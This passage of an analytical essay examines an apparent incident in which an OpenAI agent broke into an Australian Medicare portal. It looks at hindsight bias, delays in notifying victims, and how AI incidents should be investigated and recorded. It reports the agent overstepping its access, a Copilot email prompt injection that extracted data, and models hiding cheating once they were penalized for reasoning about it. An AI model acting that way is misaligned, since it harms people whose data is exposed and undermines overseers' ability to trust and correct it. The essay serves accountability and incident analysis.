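Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day reviewing past runs, or over $180 million a year. Live monitoring might cost much less, since it wouldn't require searching 50 petabytes of old data. The harm in the Medicare case was small, but an agent able to enter one government portal might have entered a system holding patients' records. OpenAI has also notified more than 100 organizations of incidents. Some monitoring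 was therefore very likely worth its cost, though nobody has published figures that would settle how much monitoring was justified.

Promises OpenAI made before June would be a better standard than any of these estimates. If it had published a deadline for telling the victims of an incident, critics could compare its conduct with that deadline. But Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had been "trying to come up with a standard to apply to our voluntary actions". Without a fixed standard, critics who already know what happened have to judge what a reasonable company would have done.

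Written advice was also available to Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. The Protective Security Policy Framework's *Policy Advisory*, online by late May 2026, told government bodies that advanced AI increased the risk from known flaws and old systems. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* summarized it as a call to fix long-neglected fundamentals. The advice was addressed to the whole government, and other warnings were arriving all the time. The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* (2026) reports that the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, issued more than 4,400 warnings in a year, about 12 a day. In hindsight, it is easy to pick out the advice from among these and read it as an ignored warning about the portal.

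An earlier audit by ANAO, the national audit office, dealt more specifically with how Services Australia handled cyber incidents. The agency accepted 10 recommendations. According to CyberMaterial, the auditors found its arrangements only "partly effective". Nobody could have predicted from the audit that an AI agent would get in, but it was a warning that the agency might respond badly to an intrusion.

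### Failing to prevent and responding slowly

Kwon apologized both for the breach, which he said "should not have happened", and for OpenAI's response, which he said was "not good enough". Hindsight can easily distort the first judgment but has much less effect on the second, because OpenAI already knew about the breach when it decided how to respond.

OpenAI had documented the breach by August 12, at most 54 days after it happened. It told Services Australia on September 10, at least 29 days later. OpenAI already knew during those 29 days that the breach had happened, so judging the delay doesn't require estimating how likely a breach had seemed beforehand. Telling the agency required only an email, and until someone fixed the flaw, another intruder might have used it. The delay was therefore clearly wrong given what OpenAI knew at the time.

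Kwon said that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that its staff had treated the matter as a technical one to discuss with their technical counterparts. By that account, the delay was reasonable given how the staff saw the matter at the time. His explanation also suggests notifying people before the company fully understands an incident, a practice OpenAI says it has adopted.

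The government was also slow. OpenAI wrote to Services Australia's address for public tips, and staff noticed the message almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on September 15, rated the incident "low" in impact, and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office learned of it on September 19, nine days after the email. That day, someone from a minister's office suggested briefing Australia's AI Safety Institute, "as we will get asked when they were advised". Officials were already thinking about how an inquiry would judge them, which is a reason to treat even dated messages with some care.

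The prime minister's office learned of the breach 92 days after it happened. Prompt notification could have removed most of the last 38 days of that delay, but it would not have kept the agent out in June. An inquiry that found only a failure to notify would have shown that OpenAI handled the breach badly, but not whether OpenAI could have prevented it.

Outcome bias may have worked in OpenAI's favor. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says the company is not expected to face consequences for the hack, which Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described as minor. If the same agent, under the same precautions, had happened to find patients' records, the public would probably have judged OpenAI much more harshly. People who think bad luck shouldn't increase the blame for a bad decision should apply the same standard to good luck.

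### What Australia's review has found so far

The Australian government ordered a rapid review in September and published its 18 recommendations on November 10. It accepted all of them but did not release the review's findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), which attributes this to the Guardian. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet conducted the review, and the title of its *Terms of Reference* indicates that the review was about the government's own arrangements. So it was not mainly an inquiry into whether OpenAI could have prevented the Medicare breach, and because the findings are unreleased, nobody outside the government can check what it concluded about that.

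Press accounts differ on whether Australia will require AI companies to report hacks. *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it will. *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that officials were asked to consider reporting rules, but that the recommendations set no rule or start date. The published wording quoted by Bot Mutiny, "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", supports the second account, although ministers may intend to go further.

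The review also asked officials to consider a new crime of failing to prevent harm. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents* explains that it could apply to a developer whose model carried out harmful actions if the developer had not taken "reasonable measures" to prevent them. A court would have to decide what was reasonable after learning of the harm, as the students did in Kamin and Rachlinski's bridge experiment, and it would have few settled customs in the field to guide it. The government will also consider requiring companies to publish their safety frameworks. This would reduce the problem, because the court could compare a company's conduct with what the company had said in a dated framework before the harm.

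### How investigators study AI incidents

Ezell and colleagues propose a framework for finding out why an AI agent caused harm, modeled on methods from aviation and other fields. They divide the possible causes into three kinds:

- system factors, such as training data, training methods, the developer's standing instructions, and the code that connects a model to its tools;
- contextual factors, such as an unclear task, too much access to tools, or misleading information;
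- cognitive errors, in which the agent overlooks something, misunderstands it, chooses badly, or carries out a choice badly.

They use "cognitive" only as a label for flaws in behavior and don't assume that agents think as people do. One incident can have causes of all three kinds, and each suggests a different fix. Considering all three makes it harder for investigators to stop at the first familiar cause, but they can still emphasize whichever one is easiest to fix.

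One example is a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that allowed a malicious email to extract confidential data. Microsoft fixed it after researchers reported it. Nobody can tell from the public record whether the assistant failed to identify the email's instructions as malicious, or identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. Those two faults need different remedies. To distinguish them, investigators would need the assistant's full inputs and outputs, any written reasoning it produced, and a history of changes to its defenses.

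Ezell and colleagues caution that an agent's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer, even though it seems to show the agent's motives. They also cite research in which penalizing a model for reasoning about cheating led it to hide the behavior. An investigator who finds one alarming sentence should therefore check how often similar sentences appear in harmless runs.

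Companies may also delete logs before anyone knows they matter. Ezell and colleagues report that, in 2025, Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a policy violation. OpenAI may have taken 54 days to find the Medicare breach. It had kept records of its internal runs, but if a customer's agent had done the same thing under a 30-day limit and nobody had flagged it, the evidence might have been gone by then.

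The public databases of AI incidents can't make up for this. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analyzed the 962 incidents then in the AI Incident Database, which volunteers and editors compile mainly from news reports. Since the database began recording public responses by the developers or users of a system, only 5.8% of new incidents have had one. The founders modeled it on aviation databases, but aviation has professional investigators who can demand records. A study of one fatal self-driving car crash identified 24 sources of risk because official investigators had published detailed reports. Most AI incidents have no such reports, and what the public knows about them comes from journalists who wrote after the harm and had little access to what anyone knew before it.

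Data on near misses is also missing. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) finds no widely used system for collecting it. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report a "serious incident" within 2 to 15 days, but defines it by harm that has already happened, such as a death or serious damage to property. California's law also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, but its provision on loss of control applies only if someone dies or is injured. On the published facts, the Medicare breach seems to meet neither law's definition. If companies report only harmful events, regulators won't know how often the same behavior ended harmlessly, so they won't have a base rate.

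### What to record beforehand

Most of the records that Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep are about the agent. Those records can explain what the agent did, but not whether the people in charge were careless. Sidhu and colleagues add organizational records, including documented safeguards, assumptions about risk, and the steps for approving decisions and raising concerns with superiors. Testing the six claims requires both kinds of record.

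| Claim | Record made before the incident |
|---|---|
| Someone understood the hazard | A dated risk assessment of the test, with a probability |
| A warning reached someone able to act | Who received each warning, and when |
| The warning stood out | All alarms from the same period, including those that staff dismissed |
| A remedy existed | The safeguards that staff considered, and those they turned on |
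| It would have worked | Complete logs, and a saved copy of the model and its settings |
| It was worth its cost | The estimated cost of each safeguard, and the reason for any refusal |

The saved copy would let AI investigators run the incident again, which nobody could do after the Paris crash. Suppose they put the same agent back in a sealed copy of its test 1,000 times, and it breaks out 3 times. The chance of a breakout was then about 0.3%, with a plausible range of roughly 0.06% to 0.9%. They can repeat the runs with a safeguard turned on and see how much the chance falls. These reruns would supply the probability in the Hand formula without asking anyone to imagine not knowing the outcome. They would work less well if the incident depended on outside websites that investigators can't copy faithfully. They would also show only what the risk was, but the company may have had no way to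 know that before the test unless it could have afforded the same 1,000 runs.

Kroll and colleagues warn that too many irrelevant documents can be worse than none, and that companies may produce paperwork for show. Complete logs also raise privacy and storage problems. A developer that can't keep everything should at least keep a random sample of runs that ended harmlessly. Saving 1 in 10,000 of a billion harmless runs would give it a sample of 100,000. Suppose investigators found that an agent had probed a blocked address shortly before a breach. If agents did the same in 0.1% of harmless runs, the sample would contain about 100 examples, and investigators could see that the probe was a much weaker warning than it looked.
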